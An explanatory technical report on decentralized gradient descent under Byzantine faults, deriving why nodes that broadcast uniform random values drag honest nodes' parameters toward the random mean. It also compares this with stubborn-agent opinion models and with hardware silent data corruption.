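# Uniform random broadcasts by Byzantine nodes in decentralized gradient descent

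## What is decentralized gradient descent, and what does a node that broadcasts random values do?

Decentralized gradient descent (DGD) trains one machine learning model on data spread across many computers, without gathering the data in one place or using a central server. Each computer keeps its own copy of the model. In every round, it averages its copy with those of the computers it is directly linked to, then adjusts the result slightly to fit its own data. If all the computers follow the procedure, their copies become nearly identical and end up close to the model that one computer holding all the data would have found. DGD is vulnerable to faulty computers because each computer uses whatever its neighbours send. Since at least 2017, researchers have tested DGD, and methods meant to protect it, with a simple fault in which one computer sends random numbers in place of its model.

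Decentralized training is needed where data cannot or should not be moved. *BRIDGE* (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2019), a paper on a protected form of DGD, mentions smart grids, sensor networks, smartphones and health records. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) adds networks of self-driving cars and robot swarms, where engineers usually cannot provide a central server at a reasonable cost. The survey uses "distributed" for systems with a server and "decentralized" for those without, but other authors swap the two words or treat them as synonyms (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019). DGD is often called "distributed gradient descent", which refers to the same algorithm.

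### The update rule

The network has M computers, called nodes, and two nodes are neighbours if a communication link joins them. Each node j has its own N training examples, which it does not share. The model has d adjustable numbers, called parameters, listed in a fixed order as a vector w. Each entry of w is called a coordinate. A linear classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each and ten classes, has d = 784 × 10 = 7,840 parameters.

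A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. The local loss f_j(w) is the average of this loss over the N examples at node j. The network should minimise the average of the local losses, (1/M) Σ_j f_j(w). No single node can compute this average, so each node j keeps its own vector w_j, and the task becomes minimising (1/M) Σ_j f_j(w_j) under the constraint that all the w_j are equal.

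DGD handles the loss and the constraint in one line. In each round node j computes

w_j(t+1) = Σ_i a_ji w_i(t) − ρ(t) ∇f_j(w_j(t)),

where the sum runs over node j itself and its neighbours. Here w_i(t) is the vector node i sent in round t, and a_ji, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight node j puts on it. The weights at each node add up to 1, so the first term is a weighted average; a node with nine neighbours might give a tenth to each of them and a tenth to itself. The gradient ∇f_j(w_j(t)) holds the slope of the local loss in each coordinate. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, hence the minus sign. The step size ρ(t) sets how far the node moves.

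A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose the weights also add up to 1 in the other direction, so that the weights which all nodes together put on any one node sum to 1. (Mathematicians call such a table of weights doubly stochastic.) Averaging then leaves the mean of all the vectors, w̄(t), exactly where it was, and only the gradients move it:

w̄(t+1) = w̄(t) − ρ(t) · (1/M) Σ_j ∇f_j(w_j(t)).

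This is nearly ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, except that each node evaluates its gradient at its own vector w_j(t) instead of at the common mean. That difference vanishes as the vectors approach one another.

Whether the nodes converge to the same model depends on the step size. Averaging pulls them towards each other, while the gradient steps pull them apart because each node's data favour a slightly different model. For example, suppose two nodes each hold a single parameter, with losses f_1(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and f_2(w) = (w + 1)²/2. Node 1 alone would settle at 1 and node 2 at −1, while the average loss has its minimum at 0. With all averaging weights equal to 1/2 and a constant step ρ, the nodes settle at ρ/(1+ρ) and −ρ/(1+ρ), which for ρ = 0.1 is about 0.09 on either side of the minimum. A constant step therefore leaves a small permanent disagreement, which can be removed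 by shrinking the step size towards zero.

The step size must not shrink too fast, though. The usual conditions, given by Fang and colleagues, are that ρ(t) never increases, tends to zero, has an infinite sum over all rounds, and has a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the nodes move as far as they need to from a poor starting point, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated error. A common choice is ρ(t) = 1/(λ(t₀ + t)), where λ measures how strongly the loss curves and t₀ is an offset. With λ = 1 and t₀ = 10, the step size is 0.1 at the start, 0.05 after ten rounds and 0.01 after ninety. If the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single minimum, this choice makes every node converge to the vector that minimises the average loss.

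### Two goals, and the comparison with a server

DGD has two goals. One is consensus, meaning all nodes should end with the same parameters. The other is a good model, which Yang and Bajwa (2017) define in *ByRDiE* by its performance on new data rather than on the training examples. They write w* for the parameters with the lowest expected loss over the population the examples come from, and ask that every node's parameters approach w* as the number of examples N grows.

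Consensus alone isn't enough, since nodes that all hold the zero vector agree but have no useful model. A node can train a tolerable model without communicating, using only its own N examples, but that model will be less accurate than one trained on everybody's examples. By the standard statistical bounds, which Yang and Bajwa quote without logarithmic terms, the excess loss shrinks like 1/√N for a node working alone and like 1/√(MN) for a system using all the examples from M nodes. With a hundred nodes, the second bound is ten times smaller. A node communicates with its neighbours to get this improvement, so any fault that makes communicating worse than working alone defeats the purpose of the network.

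Training with a server makes consensus trivial because the server holds the only copy of the model. It sends w(t) to all nodes, each node returns its gradient, and the server averages the gradients and takes a step: w(t+1) = w(t) − ρ(t) · (1/M) Σ_j ∇f_j(w(t)). This is the equation for w̄ above, with a single w in place of the separate w_j. The nodes can also rely on the server, as Yang and Bajwa (2019) stress in the first version of *BRIDGE*. A DGD node has no such trusted party and sees only the messages from its immediate neighbours. But DGD has no single machine whose failure stops the run, and no central link that must carry all traffic.

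DGD nodes also differ from nodes in the server scheme by sending parameters instead of gradients. The step size scales down a gradient before it changes the model, but parameters enter the neighbours' averages without that scaling.

### Byzantine faults

A component is called Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In it, generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. The traitors represent parts of a computer system that may malfunction in any way. As Yang and colleagues recount, the 1982 paper proved that no procedure can protect the loyal generals unless they make up more than two thirds of the total, so three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor. A crash fault is much milder, because the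 component works properly until it stops and then sends nothing.

Yang and Bajwa applied the idea to learning in ByRDiE. They define a node as Byzantine if, during any iteration, it updates its parameters by a rule other than the prescribed one or sends its neighbours something other than the intended update. A single deviation is enough, whether or not it is deliberate, so the definition covers both a hacked machine and one with a faulty chip. An honest node follows the algorithm throughout.

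If one or more nodes are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee the original aim of finding the exact minimum of the average training loss, even if the average covers only the honest nodes. The survey cites this result from a 2015 paper by Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya. This is why the definition of a good model refers to w*. If the examples at all nodes come from the same population, any weighted average of the honest nodes' losses has its minimum near w* once each node has enough examples. An algorithm can therefore still find a good model when interference from a Byzantine neighbour makes it weight the honest nodes unevenly.

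### The uniform random broadcast

Of all the things a Byzantine node might do, one of the simplest is to send noise. In the ByRDiE experiments the faulty nodes broadcast random data, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, to their neighbours in every iteration. For DGD this means the following. In round t the Byzantine node B draws d numbers independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], puts them into a vector z(t), and sends z(t) to all its neighbours in place of its parameters. In the next round it discards them and draws d new ones. An honest neighbour j with no defence computes

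w_j(t+1) = Σ_i a_ji w_i(t) + a_jB z(t) − ρ(t) ∇f_j(w_j(t)),

where the sum now runs over node j and its honest neighbours. If several of its neighbours are Byzantine, the weights it puts on them add up to its faulty weight, β. The step size multiplies the gradient but not z(t), which is at the root of plain averaging's failure against this fault. (ByRDiE itself works through the model one coordinate at a time, so a node running it receives one random number per message. The whole random vector arrives only under DGD, which Yang and Bajwa ran for comparison.)

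Papers that mention "random values" do not all mean this attack, and the differences can matter.

Broadcasting implies sending the same vector to every neighbour, but a Byzantine node with separate links could send each neighbour a different one. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent (2021)* explicitly allows for this by indexing each message by both sender and receiver, although its messages are gradients. If two honest nodes give the sender the same weight, a common vector shifts both by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them. Different vectors shift them by different amounts, which works directly against consensus.

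A Byzantine node can draw new random values each round, or it can draw one random vector and broadcast it forever, which Yang and colleagues call a "lazy" strategy. If the other nodes only average, a single lazy node eventually makes them all converge to its vector. If the node draws new values each round, there is no fixed vector to converge to.

The experimenter chooses the range of the random values, and sometimes tunes it, even though the node itself calculates nothing. For a ten-class MNIST classifier, the survey's Byzantine nodes drew every coordinate from between −1 and 0. For a larger image-recognition network with 122,410 parameters, they drew from (0, 0.00001) in odd-numbered rounds and from (0, 20) in even-numbered ones, so near-zero messages alternated with very large ones. Yang and colleagues picked both ranges after trying several strategies on their own set-up, and they say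 the (−1, 0) attack is by no means the most potent in all decentralized settings.

A faulty node can also draw its values from a non-uniform distribution, such as a Gaussian. In one experiment with a small neural network, the first version of BRIDGE had its faulty node draw from the distribution used to initialize each layer's weights, so that its message looked like an untrained model.

### How large is a random message?

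A number drawn uniformly from [0, 1] has mean 1/2, variance 1/12 and standard deviation about 0.29. Its square has mean 1/3. The squared length of z(t) is the sum of d such squares, so it is close to d/3, and the length is close to √(d/3). For the 7,840 weights of the MNIST classifier, the length is about 51.1. With so many coordinates, it barely varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

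A vector of uniform random values on [0, 1] is the sum of a constant part, with 1/2 in every coordinate, and a fluctuating part with mean zero. At d = 7,840 the constant part has length √d/2 ≈ 44.3 and the fluctuating part has length about √(d/12) ≈ 25.6, so about three quarters of the squared length comes from the part that is the same in every round. Two successive draws have a cosine of about 3/4, an angle of roughly 41 degrees, whereas two random directions in so many dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular. A node that broadcasts a fresh draw each round therefore persistently pushes its neighbours towards the point (1/2, …, 1/2) and adds noise. When several such nodes act together, some of their noise cancels, since the average of k independent draws has variance 1/(12k) per coordinate, but the push towards 1/2 remains.

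Other intervals change the balance between push and noise. If each coordinate is drawn uniformly from (a, b), it has mean (a + b)/2 and variance (b − a)²/12. The expected squared length of the whole vector is d(a² + ab + b²)/3, where d is the number of coordinates.

| Each coordinate drawn from | Mean | Variance | Typical length at d = 7,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.083 | 51 |
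| uniform on (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.083 | 51 |
| uniform on (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.333 | 51 |
| uniform on (0, 0.00001) | 0.000005 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0005 |
| uniform on (0, 20) | 10 | 33.3 | 1,022 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 1 | 89 |

Three of the rows have the same length, 51, but describe quite different attacks. Values from [0, 1] and (−1, 0) push in opposite directions, while values from (−1, 1) add noise with no average push. Values drawn from a starting distribution are usually much smaller. If the classifier's weights start with variance 1/784, a common kind of choice for a layer with 784 inputs, the whole vector has a length of about √10 ≈ 3.2, a sixteenth of the [0, 1] vector's length. Whether a length of 51 is large depends on the honest parameters. In the ByRDiE experiments these start at exactly zero, so the first random message is an extreme outlier in length, although each coordinate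 is an unremarkable number.

### What the sender has to know

The sender needs only the number d, to give its message the right length, and, in the starting-distribution variant, the layout of the model. It uses no information about the data, the loss, the honest nodes' parameters, the averaging weights or any defence.

Attacks of this kind, like the lazy constant vector, are oblivious, meaning that their messages do not depend on what honest nodes send. An adaptive attack computes its messages from the honest nodes' messages, the screening rule or the network. The survey gives an example from training with a server. Suppose the honest gradients add up to g and the Byzantine node wants the server to use some other gradient g′. It sends M g′ − g. The server averages all M messages and gets (g + M g′ − g)/M = g′. The Byzantine node has to know g to do this. A random broadcast cannot steer the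 result this precisely, because z(t) does not depend on where the honest nodes are.

### Random values and real malfunctions

Papers on Byzantine learning usually mention malfunctioning equipment alongside cyberattacks. The best evidence on whether broken equipment sends anything like uniform noise comes from large language model training, where engineers have studied silent data corruption. In these cases, hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, and the program continues with it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two for Gemini. In a later training job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total,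 to silent corruption and other numerical problems, and reports that these often needed manual investigation. The causes range from temporary glitches to permanent defects, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists latent flaws in the silicon, ageing circuits, and voltage and frequency settings that overstress the chips.

Silent faults therefore occur fairly regularly at scale, but they look rather different from a uniform random broadcast, which gets every coordinate wrong in every round. Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrongly, and ran each in step with a healthy machine on the same training task. Errors came in bursts separated by long stretches without any. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values in one type of computation were incorrect on average; on most machines the share was far below 0.01%. Some individual values were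 off by factors of a hundred or more, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length, and on nine of the fifteen machines it stayed at 1% or less.

The wrong values also have a pattern. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor and examined some 600 million corrupted outputs. About 51% had become zero, 48% were valid numbers with some bits flipped, and only 1% were infinities or error codes. The flips fell mostly on the low-order bits and least often on the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, so a typical flipped value stays fairly near the correct one. The errors also recurred at regular spacings in memory, whereas the coordinates of a uniform broadcast are independent. Some faults in the control circuits corrupted between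 20% and 75% of the output of one of the chip's processing blocks, mostly by filling it with zeros, which comes closer to a wholly false message.

Small errors can be harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at 1% of the training steps of two small language models. The faults that caused the largest immediate jump in the loss tended to fade, while faults in the part of the network that sets how strongly words influence one another barely showed at first but left the largest damage at the end. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update at every worker. In DGD, the same hardware fault would mostly make one node's parameters slightly wrong, and its neighbours would then average them in.

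All the studies concern arithmetic errors in tightly coupled data-centre machines, and Ma and colleagues assumed that the links between machines were sound. These studies do not rule out a software bug that sends the wrong block of memory, but such a bug would hardly give uniform values on [0, 1]. If a node sent random bits and its neighbours read them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, only about a quarter would fall between 0 and 1. Half would have a magnitude of at least 1, many of them dozens of orders of magnitude larger, and a few would be infinities or error codes that a simple check could catch. The nearest realistic malfunction is probably a node stuck in a restart loop that sends out a newly initialised, untrained model each round. This is the starting-distribution variant, whose message vectors are much shorter than those of the [0, 1] broadcast.

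## Why does plain averaging fail against random values?

Under plain averaging, an honest node with a Byzantine neighbour replaces a fixed share of its model in every round with numbers unrelated to the data. Gradient steps put some information back, but the step size shrinks over time while the replaced share stays the same, so in the long run the honest parameters fluctuate around the mean of the random values. This report derives the result from the update rule because the nearest published proofs treat slightly different cases. The closest, *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016), proves that a single node repeating one constant value drives all the others to that value.

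### One equation for all the honest nodes

Suppose that b of the M nodes are Byzantine and the other r = M − b are honest. Stack the honest nodes' parameter vectors as the rows of a table W(t), with r rows and d columns. Stack the b random vectors in the same way to get U(t), and the honest nodes' gradients to get G(t). Then split the averaging weights into two tables: A_R holds the weights that honest nodes put on honest nodes (themselves included), and A_B holds the weights they put on Byzantine nodes. One round of DGD is now

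W(t+1) = A_R W(t) + A_B U(t) − ρ(t) G(t).

Each row of A_B sums to β, the faulty weight of that honest node. Since all the weights at a node sum to 1, the matching row of A_R sums to 1 − β. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use the faulty weight to work out which nodes an attacker should compromise.

Averaging never mixes coordinates, so it is enough to follow one column of these tables, that is, one parameter across all the honest nodes. Every random value has mean m. Let e_j(t) be the expected value of that parameter at honest node j, minus m, and let e(t) be the column of these gaps. When node j averages, its honest neighbours contribute m plus their own gaps and its Byzantine neighbours contribute m exactly. The result is m plus an average of gaps in which the Byzantine nodes count as zero. So

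e(t+1) = A_R e(t) − ρ(t) g(t),

where g(t) is the column of expected gradients for this parameter. The mean m has dropped out of the equation. Applying the equation again and again from round 0 gives

e(t) = A_R^t e(0) − Σ_{s<t} ρ(s) A_R^(t−1−s) g(s).

The rest of the argument depends on the powers of A_R, which describe a random walk. The walk starts at an honest node, moves from node j to node i with probability a_ji, the weight node j puts on node i, and stops when it reaches a Byzantine node. The entries in row j of A_R^t sum to the probability that a walk starting at node j has not reached a Byzantine node after t steps.

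Suppose every honest node can be reached from a Byzantine node along at most L links, and every weight in use is at least η > 0. Then, wherever the marker is, it stops within the next L steps with probability at least η^L. So the probability that it is still moving after kL steps is at most (1 − η^L)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

The first term of e(t), which carries the starting parameters, therefore tends to zero. In the second term, each gradient step is multiplied by a factor that shrinks geometrically with the step's age, so only recent steps keep much of their effect, and their sizes ρ(s) tend to zero. If every gradient entry is bounded by a constant C, the second term is at most C times a weighted sum of recent step sizes, so it tends to zero too. Hence e(t) tends to zero, and the expected value of every honest parameter tends to m.

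The argument doesn't use the training data or assume a convex loss, so it also covers neural networks whose gradients stay bounded. Fang and colleagues also assume bounded gradients for their protected version of DGD, and justify this by showing that the parameters stay in a bounded region. The graph and the weights affect how fast e(t) shrinks but not where the parameters end up.

The same equation shows what goes wrong with the step-size conditions. Without faults, each row of A_R sums to 1, and a gradient step keeps its full effect on the nodes' common mean permanently. The condition that the step sizes have an infinite sum relies on this. If every honest node gives total weight β to faulty nodes, each gradient step loses a fraction β of its remaining effect every round, so the honest nodes hold roughly m plus the gradient steps from the last 1/β rounds. With β = 0.1, that is ten rounds,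 and the steps in that window shrink as training continues.

### Ten nodes, one of them faulty

Suppose ten nodes are all linked to one another, with every weight equal to 1/10. One node broadcasts random values, so β = 0.1. Each honest node j has the quadratic loss f_j(w) = (λ/2)‖w − w_j*‖², where w_j* is the best vector for its own data and λ is the curvature. Let w* now be the mean of the nine w_j*, which minimises the honest nodes' average loss. With plenty of data, w* is close to the population optimum.

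Averaging the update over the nine honest nodes gives

w̄(t+1) = (1 − β − ρλ) w̄(t) + β z(t) + ρλ w*,

where w̄ is the honest nodes' mean and z(t) is the random vector. For a constant step size, the expected value of w̄ settles where the two sides agree:

resting point = (βm + ρλ w*) / (β + ρλ).

This is a weighted average of the data's optimum w* and the vector with the random mean m in every coordinate, with weights in the ratio ρλ to β. With β = 0.1 and ρλ = 0.01, w* gets 0.01/0.11, or about 9% of the weight. With ρλ = 0.001, it gets about 1%. Averaging alone multiplies the starting point's influence by 0.9 in each round, which halves it in about 6.6 rounds.

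| | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on w* when ρλ = 0.1 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Weight on w* when ρλ = 0.01 | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Weight on w* when ρλ = 0.001 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Rounds for averaging to halve the starting point's influence | 34 | 6.6 | 1 |

Under the common 1/(λ(t₀ + t)) schedule with t₀ = 10, the weight on w* in the ten-node network falls to about 9% after 90 rounds and about 1% after 990. This schedule guarantees convergence in a healthy network, but here the model gets worse the longer it trains. The general proof does not strictly cover this example, because quadratic losses do not have bounded gradients, but the formula gives the same answer directly, since the weight on w* goes to zero as ρ does.

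A larger step size would help only until ρλ reaches 1. Beyond that, the honest nodes' differences from one another grow from round to round and training breaks down. Even at that limit, w* would get only 1/1.1, or 91%, of the weight. Real losses are also much steeper in some directions than in others, and the steepest direction limits the step size. In a direction a thousand times flatter, ρλ is then at most 0.001, so w* gets at most about 1% of the weight.

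### How the graph changes the pace

On a complete graph, every honest node receives the random values directly, but on a sparser graph some are affected only through other honest nodes. For example, if the ten nodes form a ring and each gives a third of its weight to itself and a third to each of its two neighbours, the two nodes next to the Byzantine one have β = 1/3 and the other seven have β = 0.

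The nine honest nodes form a chain with the Byzantine node connected to both ends, and the largest eigenvalue of A_R is 1/3 + (2/3)cos(π/10), about 0.967. The starting point's influence therefore eventually halves every 21 rounds, compared with every 6.6 on the complete graph, even though the Byzantine node's neighbours give its values more than three times as much weight as they would there.

Distance from the sender also protects nodes while the step size is large. If all honest nodes share the same quadratic loss and ρλ = 0.01, the weight on w* is about 11% at the sender's neighbours and about 28% at the node on the opposite side of the ring. When ρλ falls to 0.001, these weights drop to 1.3% and 3.6%.

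On a long ring with a fixed step size, the sender's influence fades by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/√(3ρλ) hops, which is roughly 6 hops at ρλ = 0.01 and 18 hops at ρλ = 0.001. On a ring of a thousand nodes, the far side would lose its model only once ρλ fell to around a millionth, which takes several hundred thousand rounds under the usual schedule. The claim that the graph does not matter therefore holds only in the limit, and a training run may end long before then.

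Gabrielli and Tolomei make a similar point about attacks in general. Their score for a set of compromised nodes adds up the weight that flows from those nodes to the honest ones over a fixed number of rounds, so positions from which messages spread quickly score higher. In a ring experiment, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) survived for only some hops from its source. On a complete graph, position makes no difference because every node is one hop from every other. Gabrielli and Tolomei also note that a test with badly placed attackers can make a defence look better than it is. Plain averaging can look better than it is for the same reason, since a run on a large sparse network with one remote Byzantine node might seem fairly healthy for quite a while.

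### What the randomness adds

The derivation used only the mean of the random values. If the Byzantine node sent exactly 1/2 in every coordinate of every message, e(t) would obey the same equation and the honest nodes would drift to the same place at the same speed. The drift happens because the Byzantine node never updates, and the fresh random numbers only add jitter around the drifting mean.

The size of this jitter is easy to work out for a complete graph with equal weights. Let each random value have variance σ², and suppose the step size has become negligible. In each round an honest parameter keeps a share 1 − b/M of its previous value and takes 1/M of each of the b random values. Once its variance V has settled, it must satisfy

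V = (1 − b/M)² V + bσ²/M², which gives V = σ²/(2M − b).

For ten nodes with one faulty and values uniform on [0, 1], σ² = 1/12 and V = 1/228. Each parameter of an honest node fluctuates around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.066, compared with 0.29 for a single random draw. Over the 7,840 weights of the MNIST classifier, the vector of these fluctuations has a length of about 5.9, while the point the nodes drift to is 44.3 from the origin.

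Extra faulty nodes speed up the drift much more than they increase the jitter. With one faulty node out of ten, averaging takes 6.6 rounds to halve the starting point's influence, and the variance is σ²/19. With five faulty nodes, halving takes one round, but the variance only rises to σ²/15 because the five draws are independent and partly cancel.

Experiments usually measure accuracy instead of distance, and the jitter can affect accuracy more than these lengths suggest. A ten-class linear classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so adding 1/2 to every weight raises all ten scores equally and changes no decision. In the quadratic example, if the Byzantine nodes sent 1/2 in every coordinate, each honest node would end up with a scaled-down copy of w* plus a constant shift, and would still rank the classes as w* does.

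Random draws take this away. When ρλ = 0.001, the copy is 1% the size of w*, and a constantly changing jitter of 0.066 per weight is added to it. If the weights in w* are of ordinary size, say 0.1 or 1, the jitter is much larger than the copy's weights. As the step size falls further, the copy keeps shrinking while the jitter remains. A constant message can do the same damage if its values differ across coordinates, as when a node sends the same random vector forever, because it then arbitrarily favours some classes over others.

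So the drift replaces what the honest nodes have learned with whatever differs between the sender's coordinates. For [0, 1] values and a classifier of this kind, that difference is the jitter. For a model whose output depends on the absolute size of its weights, such as one that predicts a temperature, the shift of 1/2 alone would ruin the predictions.

### Stubborn agents

Researchers who study how opinions spread have long used the same equation without the gradient. In the DeGroot model, each person holds a numerical opinion and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. A stubborn agent is a person who takes part but never changes their opinion.

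Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, split the weights as above, into a table Q of the ordinary agents' trust in one another and a column r of their trust in the stubborn agent. They proved that the powers of Q shrink to zero if the ordinary agents are all connected to each other, directly or through others, and at least one of them puts any trust in the stubborn agent. In the limit, the ordinary agents hold (I − Q)⁻¹ r times the stubborn agent's opinion. Each ordinary agent's trust adds up to 1, so r equals (I − Q) applied to a column of ones, and (I − Q)⁻¹ r is therefore a column of ones. This means every ordinary agent ends up with exactly the stubborn agent's opinion.

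Earlier work assumed that every ordinary agent trusts the stubborn one, but Abrahamsson and colleagues required only that at least one does. If a single agent gives the stubborn agent a trust of 0.001, the agents end up at the same point as if all of them gave it 0.5, but much more slowly.

Sundaram and Gharesifard extended this to optimisation, where each node also takes gradient steps. They studied a model with one parameter, convex losses and bounded slopes. If one node holds its value fixed, every other node can be reached from it, and the step sizes tend to zero, then all the regular nodes converge to the fixed value. The proof uses a separate result that, in DGD with arbitrary weights, all the nodes approach a common weighted average of their values as the step size vanishes. The fixed node has all the weight in that average because it ignores the other nodes' values. The paper points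 out that stubborn agents have the same effect in opinion models.

A random broadcaster resembles a stubborn agent who picks a new opinion every round without listening to anyone, so the honest parameters have no fixed limit. Their long-run behaviour is closer to that described in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), which models a society with several stubborn agents of different opinions. Ordinary people in that society meet at random and move part of the way towards the opinion of whomever they meet. Their opinions never settle or agree, although the probability distribution of the opinions does settle. The randomness in that society comes from who meets whom, whereas in DGD it comes from the messages.

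Acemoglu and colleagues also found that each ordinary agent's expected opinion ends up equal to a weighted average of its neighbours' expected opinions, with the stubborn agents' opinions held fixed. In DGD, if two Byzantine nodes draw from different intervals, say (0, 1) and (−1, 0), an honest node's expected parameter settles between −1/2 and 1/2, at a value that depends on how likely the marker from that node is to stop at each sender. The conclusion above that every node drifts to the same m holds only if all the Byzantine nodes use the same mean.

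### Why the honest nodes also stop agreeing

Whether a random broadcast also prevents consensus depends on who hears it.

On a complete graph with equal weights, every honest node receives the same set of vectors and computes the same average. The models of any two honest nodes then differ only by the step size ρ(t) times the difference between their latest gradients. This gap shrinks with the step size, so the honest nodes reach consensus, but on a useless model that jitters around m.

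On an incomplete graph the random values reach some nodes before others. Take the smallest example, a line of three nodes in which Byzantine node B is linked to honest node 1 and node 1 is linked to honest node 2. Node 1 gives a third of its weight to each of B, itself and node 2. Node 2 gives half to itself and half to node 1. Ignoring the gradients, one parameter follows

x₁(t+1) = (z(t) + x₁(t) + x₂(t))/3 and x₂(t+1) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t))/2.

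Node 1 takes in each new random value immediately, while node 2 gets only a diluted version a round later, when node 1 has already taken in another. In the long run, x₁ − x₂ has variance 4σ²/33. For values uniform on [0, 1] that is about 0.010, so the two nodes typically differ by about 0.10 in each parameter. Over 7,840 parameters, their models stay a Euclidean distance of about 8.9 apart. Shrinking the step size cannot close this gap, because the gradients play no part in it.

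A constant sender would not have this effect, since both honest nodes would converge to its value and so to each other. This is the only part of the failure that requires fresh random values. Acemoglu and colleagues make a related point about large, well-mixed societies, where most ordinary agents have nearly the same expected opinion and variance, but their opinions may still fluctuate almost independently. Nodes with similar statistics can therefore still disagree at any given moment.

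A complete graph no longer keeps the honest nodes in agreement if the sender can send a different vector to each neighbour. Sundaram and Gharesifard call only such a node "Byzantine" and call one that must send everybody the same value "malicious", so under their terms a broadcaster is malicious. With ten nodes and separate [0, 1] draws for each neighbour, the gap between two honest nodes would be a tenth of the difference between two random numbers, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 per parameter. The gap does not build up, because the next round of averaging removes it and creates a new one. Unequal weights on a complete graph also break the agreement, since the honest nodes then compute different averages from the same messages.

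### What honest nodes could still hope to achieve

Some loss is unavoidable with a Byzantine node in the network, whatever the algorithm, so plain averaging may account for only part of the failure. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) traces the study of optimisation with Byzantine agents to Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya.

In the first part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) considered n agents on a complete network, up to f of them faulty, each with its own convex cost function of one variable. They showed that no algorithm can guarantee the exact minimum of the honest agents' average cost. They therefore set a weaker goal, which was to minimise some weighted average of the honest agents' costs, with positive weights for as many honest agents as possible. No algorithm can guarantee positive weights for more than the number of honest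 agents minus f, and Su and Vaidya gave algorithms that reach this limit when n > 3f. With ten agents, three of them faulty, an algorithm can guarantee positive weights for at least four of the seven honest agents.

Plain averaging fails even this weaker test. With one variable, the minimiser of any weighted average of the honest costs lies between the lowest and highest of the honest agents' own minimisers. In the two-node example with minima at 1 and −1, this range is −1 to 1. Random values from (0, 20) have mean 10 and would pull both nodes far outside it. Values from [0, 1] have mean 1/2, which falls inside it, but that is luck and does not extend to thousands of parameters. For example, some pixels near the border of MNIST images are blank in every picture. If the loss penalises large weights, the best weight for such a pixel is exactly zero at every honest node, so no weighted average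 of the honest losses is minimised with that weight at 1/2.

Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that a single cleverer node could do harm that no algorithm can rule out if it finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest. The adversary can invent a cost function and then follow the algorithm faithfully. It picks a target and gives its function a slope there that cancels the sum of the other nodes' slopes, so the target becomes the true optimum of the combined problem.

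In the two-node example, a third node can make every node end at 10 by acting as if its loss were (w − 30)²/2. The slope of that loss at 10 is −20, which cancels the honest slopes of 9 and 11, so the three losses together are smallest at (1 − 1 + 30)/3 = 10. Nobody can tell this node from an honest one with unusual data. A random broadcaster, by contrast, visibly breaks the procedure in every round, and a method that gives up a little accuracy to limit extreme values has a reasonable chance of stopping it.

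### One sender can dictate the result of any fixed average

A single Byzantine node that knows what the honest nodes are sending can make the output of plain averaging exactly equal any vector it chooses. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved this for training with a server, and the result also appears in their conference paper from the same year, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. The proof covers every rule that combines the messages V₁, …, V_n with fixed nonzero weights, F = c₁V₁ + … + c_nV_n.

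The proof takes one line. The sender sends

V_n = (U − c₁V₁ − … − c_{n−1}V_{n−1}) / c_n.

The rule multiplies the Byzantine vector by c_n, which gives U minus everyone else's contribution, and then adds that contribution back, leaving U. The vector described earlier, which produces g′ in place of the true average gradient, is the special case of equal weights. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could defend itself by setting c_n to zero, but it would have to know which sender is Byzantine.

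The result applies to DGD because a node's averaging step is also a fixed linear rule, with the weights a_ji in place of the c_i. Byzantine node B can set node j's average to U by sending (U − S)/a_jB, where S is the weighted sum of the vectors that node j gets from everyone else. If B also knows node j's gradient, it can account for the gradient step and set w_j(t+1) to any value.

In the ten-node network with equal weights, B can move the average to any value U by sending 10U − 9w̄, where w̄ is the honest nodes' current mean. All honest nodes compute the same average, so B can control all nine with one message. If they hold 0.2 in some coordinate and B wants 0.5, it sends 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. B needs to send an extreme value only once, because in the next round the honest nodes already hold 0.5, apart from their gradient steps, and B can keep them there by sending numbers close to 0.5.

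Yang and colleagues remark that with this strategy, the size of the false vector grows with the number of nodes, which makes it easier to detect. In a decentralised network, the sender also has to reach nodes it has no link to.

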